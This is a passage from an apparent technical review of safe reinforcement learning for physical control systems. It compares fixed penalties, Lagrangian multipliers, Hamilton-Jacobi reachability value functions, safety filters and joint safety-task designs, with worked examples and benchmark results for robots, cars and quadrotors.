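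Adaptive multipliers tend to make the cost swing around the limit, because the multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit and stays high for a while after the cost has fallen. With the point robot, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 112 training epochs on average and took about seven epochs, or 140,000 steps, to recover each time. CSPO exceeded it in 66 epochs and recovered in about three. But on the point robot's button task, CSPO had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian (104 versus 83).

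Rankings like these can change from one study to the next. In 2025, Hazra and colleagues used the same software library and limit. They found that FOCOPS, which computes an improved controller and then fits a network to it, earned high returns on the half-cheetah but had trouble meeting the limit. In the 2026 comparison, FOCOPS had an average cost of only 20.3 on that robot and a return of 2,871, well above CSPO's. The difference may come from the settings or from chance, since such studies can do only a few runs.

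### The case against fixed penalties

The most common complaint about penalties is that the right coefficient is hard to find. *CSPO* argues that a badly chosen penalty factor leads either to persistent violations or to needless caution. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) compared fixed penalty coefficients on five simulated robots. Coefficients of 0.1 or less gave higher rewards and more violations, while 1, 10 and 100 usually gave fewer violations and lower rewards. None reliably met the constraint. On the half-cheetah, violations fell quickly at first but rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the robot learned to earn more reward, so a test stopped early would have made the penalty look effective.

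How the penalty enters the reward also matters. *Learning the Optimal Power Flow* (2024) describes two designs for controlling an electricity grid. One subtracts a penalty proportional to each violation from the task reward. If a 1 per cent overload saves 2 units of cost and incurs a penalty of 1, the controller does better by overloading the line. The other design replaces the task reward with the penalty in invalid states and adds an offset to the reward in valid ones. Savings from an overload then no longer add to the reward, but the reward jumps at the boundary between valid and invalid states, which makes the values harder for a network to fit.

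*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) uses a smooth quadratic penalty and tightens the constraints by a safety margin. The margin leaves some room for the small violations that a smooth penalty tolerates, but according to the paper, the penalty's weight still needs careful tuning.

Large penalties can also discourage exploration. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 10 by crossing a narrow bridge, but its exploratory actions make it fall off one time in ten. With a penalty p for falling, the average outcome of an attempt is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1p, which is negative for any p above 90. A program that estimates the value of crossing from its own attempts will then learn to avoid the bridge, even though the best controller would still cross it without risk.

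The third objection concerns the gradients that adjust the network's weights. Let g be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and let s be its steepness, which measures how strongly g responds to small changes in the weights. A gradient step of size η on a penalty of κg reduces the excess by about

η κ s²

If the excess is 10 and s is 1, a step with ηκ = 10 removes the excess exactly, but if s is 10, the same step is a hundred times too large. *CSPO* divides its correction by s², so each step removes roughly the same fraction of the excess whatever the value of s. Hazra and colleagues attribute the low returns of IPO and P3O in their tests to a related problem, the abrupt change of gradient at the limit. Their penalty gradually turns into a small bonus once the cost is below the limit.

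Very large penalties also make errors in the value function more damaging. An error of 1 per cent in a value of −500 is 5 units, enough to hide a difference of 1 or 2 between two safe actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues warn that too high a penalty can make neural network training numerically unstable.

### Why designers still use them

A fixed penalty works with any standard algorithm and needs no separate estimate of the cost. Adaptive methods remove the need to choose a penalty, but they have other settings that must be chosen. In *CSPO*'s tests, PPO-Lagrangian often became too cautious when its multiplier started high, and could exceed the limit for long periods when the multiplier started low. CSPO was less sensitive, but its correction strength was still chosen separately for walking and navigation tasks. Hazra and colleagues used a different value of their main safety setting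 for each of three groups of tasks.

Thomas and colleagues also had to tune the methods they compared with their own. For Lagrangian relaxation, they tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for a coefficient. The best value was 1,000 for the hopper and the cheetah but 1 for the ant and the humanoid. Their own method calculated its penalty from the observed rewards and used the same settings for all four robots.

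The recent benchmarks also favour adaptive multipliers by setting a cost limit of 25. A designer is unlikely to guess the particular penalty that a positive limit requires, whereas any penalty above the threshold works for a limit of zero. The results in *CSPO* are good evidence against fixed penalties for cost budgets but provide little evidence about tasks in which the controller must never fail.

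### What a clean test can show

A controller that fails in 3 per cent of episodes still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 independent episodes without a failure. A test of 100 episodes with no failures therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 episodes with no failures.

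Even these figures are valid only if the episodes differ. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues always started the pendulum upright and at rest, and in the tests without noise neither the controller nor the simulator was random. All 100 episodes of a given controller were therefore identical, and its perfect score rests on a single 200-step trajectory.

An experiment with few training runs may not show that a method sometimes produces dangerous controllers. If one run in five produces a dangerous controller, there is a 33 per cent chance that five runs will produce none. With 25 runs, that chance falls to 0.4 per cent.

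More runs and episodes narrow these margins, but they cover only the situations that arise in the test. When states are continuous, no test can try every state in the viability kernel. Tseng's cart failed when it accelerated to the right and reached combinations of states and actions that had rarely or never occurred in the first stage of training.

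## Can a neural network learn the viability kernel?

Tests cannot try every state, but a function that classified every state as viable or unviable would let a controller stay in the kernel without any penalty. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, defines such a function from safety margins instead of rewards. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit of grid-based reachability methods at about five continuous state variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the function in larger systems.

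### The safety value function

Let g(x) be a safety margin that is negative in the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value function V, which now measures a margin and not a return, is

V(x) = max over controllers u of { min over t ≥ 0 of g(xₜ) }

V is the smallest margin g along the safest trajectory. For the braking car, g is the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. At speed v, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop under full braking, so at distance d from the wall, V = d − v²/10. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m, so V is 10 if the car starts braking 50 m from the wall and −10 if it starts at 30 m, where it has 10 m too little room to stop.

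The kernel is the set where V is at least zero. If V(x) ≥ 0, the controller that attains the maximum keeps every margin at or above zero, so the system never enters the failure set. Conversely, if x is viable, some controller keeps every margin at or above zero, so V(x) cannot be negative. If V(x) = 0, the system reaches the edge of the failure set under the maximizing controller but does not cross it. In the car example, touching the wall counts as a crash, so the kernel is the set where V is above zero.

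The smallest margin along a trajectory is either the present margin or the smallest one still to come. The action cannot change the present margin, so the safest choice is the action that leads to the highest safety value:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }

Value iteration on this equation, starting from V = g, matches the grid algorithm for the kernel. After n passes, the states with V ≥ 0 are exactly the set Kₙ.

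Hamilton-Jacobi reachability usually adds a disturbance, such as wind or another driver, and treats it as an opponent. The maximum over actions then becomes a maximum over actions of the minimum over disturbances, and V ≥ 0 means the system can stay safe whatever the disturbance does.

### Why the equation has several solutions

Suppose a system can never leave its current state, which has margin 1. The equation is then V = min{1, V}, which holds for every V up to 1. The true value is 1, but a program that starts from −5 will stay at −5. Guesses of −5 and 0 remain 5 apart after any number of updates, so the update is not a contraction. In any system, a constant below every margin also solves the equation, and it labels every state unsafe.

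Wrong solutions can only underestimate the true safety value. In any solution, a state's value is at most its own margin and at most the value of its best next state. If the system always moves to the best next state, the values along the trajectory never fall, so every margin along it is at least as high as the starting value. The true safety value of the starting state is therefore at least that high too.

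In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for a version that only labels states safe or unsafe. Every solution, except the one that labels everything unsafe, marks out a set that the system can stay in forever but cannot enter from outside. For example, if a robot could stay safely on either of two separate platforms, a solution might label only one of them safe.

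Starting from V = g avoids the wrong solutions as long as the program stores exact values. A network makes errors as it trains, and an accidental underestimate can become permanent because V = min{1, V} does not push it back up. Castellano and colleagues guard against this by adding known safe states to the training data, which helped stop their network from labelling everything unsafe. In preliminary tests on an inverted pendulum, their method did better than a discounted one.

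### What discounting costs

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the discounted equation that most later work uses:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }

This update is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most δ in every state, their highest next-state values also differ by at most δ. Taking the minimum with the same g(x) cannot increase the difference, multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γδ, and adding the same (1 − γ) g(x) to both leaves it unchanged. The equation therefore has only one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting point. In the state with margin 1, that solution is V = 1. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value.

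For any γ below 1, however, the solution can be wrong about which states are safe. Take an unviable state where the margin is 1 for ten steps and −1 from then on, whatever the controller does. After failure, V is −1. One step before failure it is (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ. Each further step back multiplies the distance between V and 1 by γ, so ten steps before failure

V = 1 − 2γ¹⁰

With γ = 0.9 this is +0.30, which wrongly labels the state safe. With γ = 0.99 it is −0.81, which has the right sign.

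Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends before the failure, the system counts as having survived, so the discounted value is never below the true one. The only errors are therefore non-viable states classified as viable.

A penalised value with zero rewards always has the right sign, as in the satellite example. With a penalty of 1, a state that must fail in k steps has value −γᵏ, and a viable state has value 0.

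| Steps to failure | Discounted safety value, γ = 0.9 | Discounted safety value, γ = 0.99 | Penalised value, γ = 0.9 | Penalised value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.90 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| 10 | +0.30 | −0.81 | −0.35 | −0.90 |
| 50 | +0.99 | −0.21 | −0.005 | −0.61 |
| 100 | +1.00 | +0.27 | −0.00003 | −0.37 |

The safety value has the wrong sign when failure is 7 or more steps away at γ = 0.9, and 69 or more at γ = 0.99. The penalised value never has the wrong sign, but it can be as small as −0.005, which a network error of 0.01 makes indistinguishable from 0. In practice, both values miss distant failures. A higher γ helps both but slows learning. Reducing an initial error tenfold takes about 22 rounds of value iteration at γ = 0.9 and 229 at γ = 0.99.

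The scale of the margin matters as well. If the margin after failure is −0.1 instead of −1, the value ten steps before failure is 1 − 1.1γ¹⁰, which is slightly positive even at γ = 0.99. In general, if the margin is 1 for k steps and −b afterwards, the sign is right only if

b > 1/γᵏ − 1

The required b grows exponentially with the time to failure, just as the penalty threshold does, so a designer who uses the discounted safety equation still has to choose a large enough number.

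Two variants avoid false claims of safety, at least when the values are exact. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margin itself, so a margin t steps ahead counts as γᵗg. Multiplying by a positive number does not change the sign, and they prove that the corresponding update is a contraction. They work with the problem of reaching a target and note that avoiding failure is analogous, which gives

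V(x) = min{ g(x), γ max over a of V(f(x, a)) }

In the ten-step example, V is −γ¹⁰, the same as the penalised value. The variant has the same weakness. Over an infinite horizon, every positive margin shrinks to zero, so V is 0 throughout the kernel and does not show how safe a viable state is.

Hsu and colleagues instead require the system to reach a target without failing first. An episode that ends before reaching the target counts against the controller, so discounting makes the estimate too cautious. For the car, a designer could make standstill the target, since a car that has stopped before the wall can stay there.

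### Learning from sampled transitions

One way to train a network on these equations is reinforcement learning. The program records transitions from a simulator or a real machine and fits the network to the right-hand side of the discounted equation. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, use the version that scores actions:

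Q(x, a) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over a′ of Q(f(x, a), a′) }

The program needs no equations of motion because each recorded transition supplies the next state f(x, a). However, each update carries information about a failure back only one step.

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on a simulated humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They estimated the safety of fixed controllers, so the equation had no maximum over actions. When trained with the one-step discounted equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training, the network labelled 49 per cent of unsafe states as safe on flat ground, and 60 per cent both on rough ground and among moving obstacles.

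Their own method looks ahead a random number of steps, 100 on average before they cap it at the length of the recording. The target is the worst margin along the way, and it includes the network's estimate at the final step only with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. This makes the update a contraction without discounting the margins. The share of unsafe states labelled safe fell to 0.2 per cent on flat ground and to 6–7 per cent in the two harder tasks.

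Slow propagation seems a likelier main cause of the one-step method's errors than discounting. When Chen, Li and colleagues tested a one-step version of their own method, which has no discount on margins, its errors were almost as frequent (47 to 60 per cent). Training for only 2,000 gradient steps may have made the slow propagation worse. The gap was smaller on the real robot, where the long look-ahead labelled 20 per cent of unsafe states as safe on flat ground and 31 per cent among obstacles, compared with 45 and 72 per cent for the one-step discounted method.

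### Fitting the continuous-time equation

The other route starts from known equations of motion. Let V(x, t) be the best smallest margin between time t and a fixed end time T. Shrinking the time step in the safety Bellman equation gives

min{ g(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over a of ∇V · f(x, a) } = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x)

Here f is the rate of change of the state, and ∇V contains the slopes of V with respect to each state variable. The equation means that V never exceeds the present margin and, wherever it is below that margin, stays constant along the safest trajectory.

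The car's safety value V = d − v²/10 satisfies this equation when T is far away. V then does not depend on t, and its slopes are 1 with respect to distance and −v/5 with respect to speed. With a as the braking rate, distance falls at rate v and speed at rate a, so the second term is

−v + (v/5) a

The maximum is at full braking, a = 5, where the term is exactly zero.

DeepReach trains a network to satisfy the equation at randomly sampled states and times. The equation provides a training signal everywhere, so the designer needs no labelled examples of safe and unsafe states. But the network must get both the values and the slopes of V right. The car uses the slope with respect to speed to decide when to brake, and small ripples in V can reverse that slope's sign. DeepReach uses sinusoidal networks because they represent slopes well, but according to *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability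 for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, these networks tend to produce ripples where the safety boundary has corners.

### The gradient-free method

That paper, from September 2026, combines the two routes. Its method works in discrete time and trains backwards from the end time, where V = g is known exactly. It needs no discounting because each step back starts from values already learned. The method splits the horizon into windows, each with its own network, and freezes each network before training the one for the preceding window. If the horizon is at least T_f, any state that survives it is viable, so the exact result would be the kernel. With a shorter horizon, the set also includes states that fail later.

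The method finds good actions by trying them instead of using slopes. For the car, it would compare the network's values for the next state under full braking and no braking. With several controls, it tests each control and disturbance at its upper and lower limits. A second network learns to imitate the best choices. Before freezing a window, the method simulates trajectories and corrects the values, giving extra weight to states the network labelled safe but that led to failure.

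The comparison covered systems with 10 to 80 dimensions. DeepReachMPC is a successor to DeepReach that adds a planner. The reinforcement learning baseline for the two cars was the method of Hsu and colleagues, and the baseline for the other systems was an algorithm that trains a controller against an adversary. The false-safe rate is the share of failing states that the network labelled safe.

| System and measure | DeepReachMPC | Reinforcement learning | Gradient-free method |
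|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars in a narrow passage (10 dimensions): success rate | 2.5% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| Quadrotor at a gate (13 dimensions): success rate | 0.6% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Quadrotor at a gate: false-safe rate | 2.0% | 67.7% | 0.14% |
| Network system (40 dimensions): mean squared error | 0.007 | 1.717 | 0.006 |
| Network system (80 dimensions): mean squared error | 0.026 | 5.886 | 0.023 |

The quadrotor's success rate was low mostly because the test started it in random states, and from most of these gravity was bound to push its vertical speed past the limit. Still, the new controller succeeded more than twice as often as a carefully tuned sampling-based planner, whose success rate was 2.1 per cent. The network was also conservative, labelling as unsafe about a fifth of the states from which its own controller succeeded.

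DeepReachMPC was almost as accurate as the new method on the 80-dimensional system but failed on the 13-dimensional quadrotor. The larger system splits into small, similar parts, which is also why its exact solution is known. The number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Corners in the safety boundary and long horizons seem to matter more. In the two-car task, replacing the windows with a single network cut the success rate from 99.7 to 9.3 per cent.

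Testing only the limits of each control can miss safe actions when time steps are long. On a narrow mountain ridge, for example, a vehicle that could only steer fully left or fully right would fall off, although gentler steering would keep it safe. Without disturbances, this can only make the exact solution too cautious, and the error goes to zero as the time step shrinks.

### How small errors become false claims of safety

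V passes through zero at the kernel's boundary, so even a small error can change its sign there. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε, it can mislabel only states whose true value is within ε of zero. For the car, a crash is certain from 39.6 m at 20 m/s, but an error of 0.5 m is enough to mislabel that state as safe.

In high dimensions, a thin layer at the boundary can contain most of the states. Suppose the kernel is a ball and the network overestimates its radius by 1 per cent. About 3 per cent of the states labelled safe are then unviable in three dimensions, but 55 per cent are unviable in 80 dimensions, because the overestimate multiplies the volume by 1.01⁸⁰, or about 2.2.

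A low false-safe rate can also understate the risk that a state labelled safe will lead to failure. The quadrotor failed from about 95 per cent of starting states, and the network labelled 0.14 per cent of those safe, or 0.13 per cent of all states. But it labelled only 3.7 per cent of all states safe, so roughly one in thirty of the states it labelled safe led to failure.

The obvious remedy is to treat a state as safe only if its estimated value is above some positive cut-off c. The exact safety value suits this better than a penalised value. If V(x) ≥ c, the safety Bellman equation guarantees an action whose next state also has a value of at least c, so the system can keep its value at or above c. The set that left the car 2 m beyond its stopping distance is the set where V ≥ 2. By contrast, the satellite could not necessarily stay among the states with the highest penalised values.

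This guarantee weakens over time when V is estimated. If the estimate is off by at most ε, each decision can lose up to 2ε of margin, because the action that looks best can be that much worse than the best one, as with estimated returns. With an error of 0.1 m and ten decisions per second, a car that brakes for 4 s could in the worst case lose 8 m of margin. A uniform error bound therefore ensures safety over a long trajectory only if the cut-off allows for the loss at every decision.

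The safety value can also be hard for a network to represent. El-Hajj and colleagues show that over a finite horizon T, the value function is Lipschitz if the dynamics and the margin are, so it has no jumps. But without discounting, their bound on its slope grows as e^(LT), which is about 3,000 times the slope of the margin for L = 1 and T = 8. Over an infinite horizon, the value can jump. In the drifting system with g = 1 − x, the value at x = 0 is 1 because the system can stay there, while every positive x leads to failure.

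### Using the network as a safety filter

A learned safety value can protect a controller that does not account for safety. At each step, the task controller proposes an action, and a safety filter predicts the next state and checks that state's safety value. If the value is at or above the cut-off, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes a safer one, usually the action with the highest safety value.

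Without a filter, the car that starts 65 m from the wall at 20 m/s never brakes. A filter with a cut-off of 0 lets the car hold its speed for one second and then brakes fully, which is the safe alternative from the earlier proof. Such a filter is called least restrictive because it intervenes only when the proposed action would take the car out of the safe set.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) tested the idea on a real quadrotor while it was learning to fly. The filter used a simple point-mass model and also intervened when new observations cast doubt on that model. The quadrotor learned a suitable controller without crashing, and it retreated from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced during flight.

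The gradient-free method provided a filter for simulated race cars with a top speed of 10 m/s. The network's input was a 128 × 128 pixel overhead image and measurements such as speed and steering angle. Without the filter, the task controller crashed in 56 per cent of trials on the training tracks and 48 per cent on new ones. With the filter, there were no crashes in 50 trials, at average speeds above 9 m/s, though this result is still consistent with a crash rate of almost 6 per cent. On a small physical car, the filter prevented collisions for ten laps, whereas the unfiltered controller collided three times in its first lap.

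Rietz and colleagues use a warehouse robot with separate controllers for moving, grasping and placing. One controller can undo another's work, for instance by dropping an item. Earlier work penalized such transitions with a large negative reward. Rietz and colleagues instead filter out the actions that lead to them, and report better performance and fewer violations.

A filter's reliability depends on its value function. With the discounted equation at γ = 0.9, the filter would admit the ten-step example state, whose value is +0.30. The value turns negative only six steps before the crash, when no action can prevent the crash. Raising the cut-off reduces this risk, but Castellano and colleagues point out that it also limits exploration.

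Least restrictive filters tend to intervene late and hard, as the car's full braking shows. A common alternative is a control barrier function, which limits how much of the remaining safety value the system may use up in one step:

V(next state) ≥ (1 − α) V(x)

At 65 m and 20 m/s, V is 25. With α = 0.5, the next value must be at least 12.5, so the car immediately starts braking at about 1.7 m/s². The race cars used this type of filter, which gives smoother control but restricts the task controller earlier and requires the designer to choose α.

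Neither kind of filter accounts for the task when it overrides an action. A delivery robot that always takes the shortest route may reach a blocked passage, where the filter stops it at every attempt, even though a detour would have been safe and quick. The task controller has to learn with the filter in place to find the detour.

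## How can safety and task performance be learned together without a fixed penalty?

A safety filter overrides the task controller without regard to the task. Several designs avoid this by giving one controller both objectives. None uses a single fixed penalty for failure, but each depends on another quantity being large enough or accurate enough.

### A separate multiplier for every state

Let S(x, u) be the smallest margin g along the trajectory from state x under controller u. The safety value V(x) of the previous section is the largest S(x, u) that any controller can achieve. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used S as a constraint on the ordinary return G:

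maximise the average of G(x, u) over viable starting states and of S(x, u) over unviable ones, with S(x, u) ≥ 0 for every viable starting state x

When the controller starts from a viable state, it maximizes task performance without ever failing; otherwise, it only keeps the worst violation small. If the starting states include the whole viability kernel, any controller that meets the constraint will stay safe when started anywhere in the kernel.

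The program doesn't know in advance which states are viable. Yu and colleagues therefore give each state its own Lagrange multiplier λ(x) and solve

max over u of min over λ ≥ 0 of the average of { G(x, u) + λ(x) S(x, u) }

The multiplier rises in states from which the controller fails and falls in states where the controller keeps a positive margin. In an unviable state it would rise forever, so the program caps it. The capped problem's solution approaches the original problem's solution as the cap goes to infinity, provided both problems have unique solutions.

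Any finite cap acts as a fixed penalty in the unviable states. Suppose one action there yields a return 5 higher than another but increases the worst violation by 0.01. The controller chooses the safer action only if the cap is above 500.

The convergence theorem covers deterministic systems and guarantees only a local optimum. It requires the value estimates to update fastest, the controller more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Yu and colleagues reported that their method met the constraints and achieved competitive returns in their own tests on Safety Gym and a second suite.

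### Random outcomes and recovery

The worst violation, S, can be the same whether or not a system recovers. Suppose a drone is 3 m below its minimum altitude. Whether it climbs back at once or hovers 2 m below the minimum for the rest of the flight, its worst violation is 3 m. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) replaces S with C(x, u), the expected discounted sum of violations, which is lower if the drone climbs back.

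Their method, RESPO, also allows random dynamics and random actions. From most states there may then be some chance of failure whatever the controller does, so a state is no longer simply viable or unviable. Let φ(x) be the probability of ever failing from x under a controller that minimises C. RESPO maximises the average of

(1 − φ(x)) G(x, u) − φ(x) C(x, u)

and requires C to be zero to the extent that failure is avoidable. For deterministic systems that can continue after failing, Ganai and colleagues prove that the optimal controller returns to safety whenever that is possible in finite time, if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

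A network p(x) estimates φ(x) during training. Its training target is 1 in the failure set and γ times its estimate for the next state elsewhere. The factor γ makes the estimate converge, but it also turns p into the expected discounted risk. With γ = 0.99, a state from which failure is certain in 100 steps has p = 0.37, so the return still keeps 63 per cent of its weight there.

RESPO needs four learning speeds, because p must learn more slowly than the controller but faster than the multiplier. The proof that it converges to a local optimum assumes finite sets of states and actions. It also assumes that the network can represent a controller that is safe from every starting state where safety is possible.

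The scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, RESPO had the highest return of the constrained methods on a simulated half-cheetah, with no violations. On a button-pressing task, the method of Yu and colleagues had a slightly higher return than RESPO but over three times as many violations. A Lagrangian method with a cost limit of zero had few violations in Ganai and colleagues' tests, but its return was close to zero. RESPO was sensitive to its learning rates, and making p learn faster or more slowly lowered the return.

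### A budget for the task cost

The epigraph form needs no multiplier, because it turns the task itself into a safety constraint. Altarovici, Bokanowski and Zidani developed it for continuous-time control in 2013 and solved a two-dimensional problem numerically. Suppose the task is to minimise a total cost. The controller receives a budget b, and overspending counts as a failure:

W(x, b) = max over u of min{ S(x, u), b − total cost }

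W is at least zero exactly when some controller stays both safe and within the budget. The smallest budget for which this holds is the lowest cost of any safe controller. An earlier section added a budget for risk to the state. Here the budget is for the task, and one reachability problem on the enlarged state (x, b) covers both objectives:

W(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over a of W(f(x, a), b − ℓ(x)) }

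where ℓ(x) is the cost of a step.

Suppose a robot can reach its charger by three routes. The last three columns give the smaller of the margin and the unspent budget.

| Route | Cost | Smallest margin | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut across a drop | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Narrow path | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wide path | 5 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 2 |

With a budget of 3, the narrow path is best and W is 0. Any smaller budget makes W negative, so 3 is the lowest safe cost. With a budget of 1, the robot takes the shortcut, because the narrow path would exceed the budget by 2, which counts as worse than the shortcut's violation of 1. With a budget of 7, it takes the wide path, whose cost is 2 higher than necessary.

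When b is the smallest sufficient budget, any controller that achieves W ≥ 0 is safe and has a cost of at most b, and no safe controller has a lower cost. Every optimal controller therefore also solves the constrained problem, as a safe value function guarantees in the exact theory. This argument holds without an upper bound on the time to failure, because a late violation lowers S as much as an early one.

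*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) presents a neural version for deterministic systems. The method starts from random states with random budgets and trains networks for W and for a controller that takes the budget as an input. It then finds the smallest sufficient budget for many states by repeatedly halving an interval. For the robot, starting from the range 0 to 8, it would try 4 (enough), 2 (too little) and then 3. Another network learns to predict this budget from the state.

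The epigraph form is equivalent to the constrained problem, but So and Fan do not prove that training finds W. The equation for W can also have several solutions, like the undiscounted safety Bellman equation.

The harder tests used a hopper and an F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables. The hopper had to stop in a target region without tipping over, and the jet had to settle at a low altitude inside a narrow corridor. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation and the percentage that reached the target region and stayed there.

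| Method | Hopper: safe | Hopper: stayed at target | F-16: safe | F-16: stayed at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 89 | 0 | 92 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 68 | 66 | 66 | 74 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Adaptive multiplier, cost limit 0 | 72 | 9 | 83 | 1 |
| Epigraph form | 83 | 84 | 82 | 84 |

Some starting states may have been unviable, so 100 per cent safety may have been impossible. The multiplier method performed poorly on the task. According to So and Fan, this is because the multiplier grows steadily when the cost limit is zero, until the safety penalty outweighs the task cost.

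The budget also affected the results for the F-16. With the budget fixed at 0, 79 per cent of runs were safe and 84 per cent stayed at the target. With a budget of 1.8, safety rose to 86 per cent, but only 2 per cent of runs stayed at the target. With the predicted budget, almost 86 per cent of runs were safe and almost 84 per cent stayed at the target.

The comparison is less informative about fixed penalties, because So and Fan tried only the weights 0, 1 and 10, and their penalty grew with the size of each violation, unlike the one-off penalty in the exact theory. In a simpler test, where a point mass had to stay within position and speed limits, a weight of 10 kept every run safe, at a cost only 1 per cent above that of the epigraph form.

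### Capping the task value with the safety value

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues published the most recent of these designs in October 2026, in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learns a safety value Y and a task value Q together, and Y limits how large Q can become. For a deterministic system without disturbances, the updates are

Y(x, a) ← (1 − γ) M g(x) + γ min{ M g(x), Y(x′, u(x′)) }

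Q(x, a) ← (1 − γ) min{ r(x, a), M g(x) } + γ min{ r(x, a) + max over a′ of Q(x′, a′), Y(x, a) }

Here x′ is the next state, u chooses the action with the highest Q, and M is a scale factor, written K in the paper. The first line is the discounted safety equation, applied to the program's current controller instead of the safest one. The second line reduces to the ordinary Bellman update, r + γ max Q, when Y and the scaled margin are large. If an action leads to failure and Y is sufficiently negative, Q is also negative, however large the action's reward. Rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R, so Q need not be negative for any action that keeps the system safe. The full version also includes an adversary that chooses disturbances.

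The scale factor matters because the cap also applies to safe states. Suppose a robot can stay forever either near the edge of a platform, with margin 0.5 and reward 1 per step, or further in, with margin 2 and reward 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 10 and 6. The updates converge to the following values:

| M | Near the edge | Further in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 22 | 10 | 6 |

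Both places are safe, so the robot should stay near the edge. With M = 10, the cap makes it choose the other place and give up 4 of a possible 10.

The two updates also depend on each other. A tiny change in Q can change which action looks best, and Y then jumps to the safety value of a different controller. Each update is a contraction when the other quantity is held fixed, but the combination may not be. Rao and colleagues therefore make Y learn faster than Q, so that the ratio of Y's step size to Q's grows without limit. With step sizes of 1/n^0.6 for Y and 1/n for Q, for example, Q would be learning 100 times more slowly than Y after 100,000 updates, so Y could settle while the controller barely changes.

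For finite tables, they prove that Q converges to values whose controller stays in the kernel and earns the highest return of any controller that does. The scale factor must be at least

M* = (2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ)

where δ is the smallest unscaled safety value in the kernel under any controller that stays there. This equals the smallest margin g of any state in the kernel, because such a controller never meets a smaller margin and a safety value never exceeds the present one. For the robot, R = 1 and δ = 0.5 give M* = 22, as in the table. On a finer grid, the kernel usually contains states closer to failure, so δ shrinks and M* grows. If δ is zero, no finite M meets the condition.

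A further theorem is meant to cover smaller values of M. It compares the result with controllers whose safety value is at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)M) in every state of the kernel. When M is below M*, this threshold exceeds δ and no such controller exists, so the theorem adds nothing for these values of M.

The convergence proof has two other demanding assumptions. First, the unscaled Y must be below zero by a fixed amount for certain actions, at least one for every way of leaving the kernel. Discounting can prevent this by making the safety value of a doomed state positive, and no scale factor can change the sign. Second, learning must bring Q close to a set of tables that already rank safe actions above unsafe ones. A table of zeros is not close enough, so the proof does not show that learning from scratch succeeds. The guarantee also covers only the final controller, not the actions tried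 during training.

Rao and colleagues tested the tabular method on a point mass, using a grid of 60,379 states. The mass had to keep its position between −1 and 1 while the reward drew it towards 1.2. Every method in the table avoided failure, and the table lists how much return each lost compared with the best safe controller.

| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint update, M = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
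| Joint update, M = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint update, M = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |
| Best-looking task action among the safe ones | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Least restrictive filter | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The joint update recovered the optimum at the largest scale, but at half that scale it did worse than the simple alternatives. The grid positions nearest the limit had a margin of 0.01, for which the formula requires M to be about 10,100 at γ = 0.99. Value iteration restricted to safe actions needs no scale factor, but it needs the kernel first. The joint update learns safety and the task at the same time.

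### Neural tests of the joint update

The proof does not cover JointSAC, the neural version. It requires the ratio of the safety network's learning rate to the task network's to grow without limit, but JointSAC keeps that ratio at two throughout training. Rao and colleagues chose M separately for each robot, using the largest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training. These values ranged from 200 to 1,200.

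They tested it on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary pushed the robot. The table shows average returns on five of them, with the average cost per episode in brackets. Each figure comes from five training runs and 1,500 test episodes.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 999 (0.00) | 1,000 (0.00) | 506 (0.60) |
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) |
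| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) |
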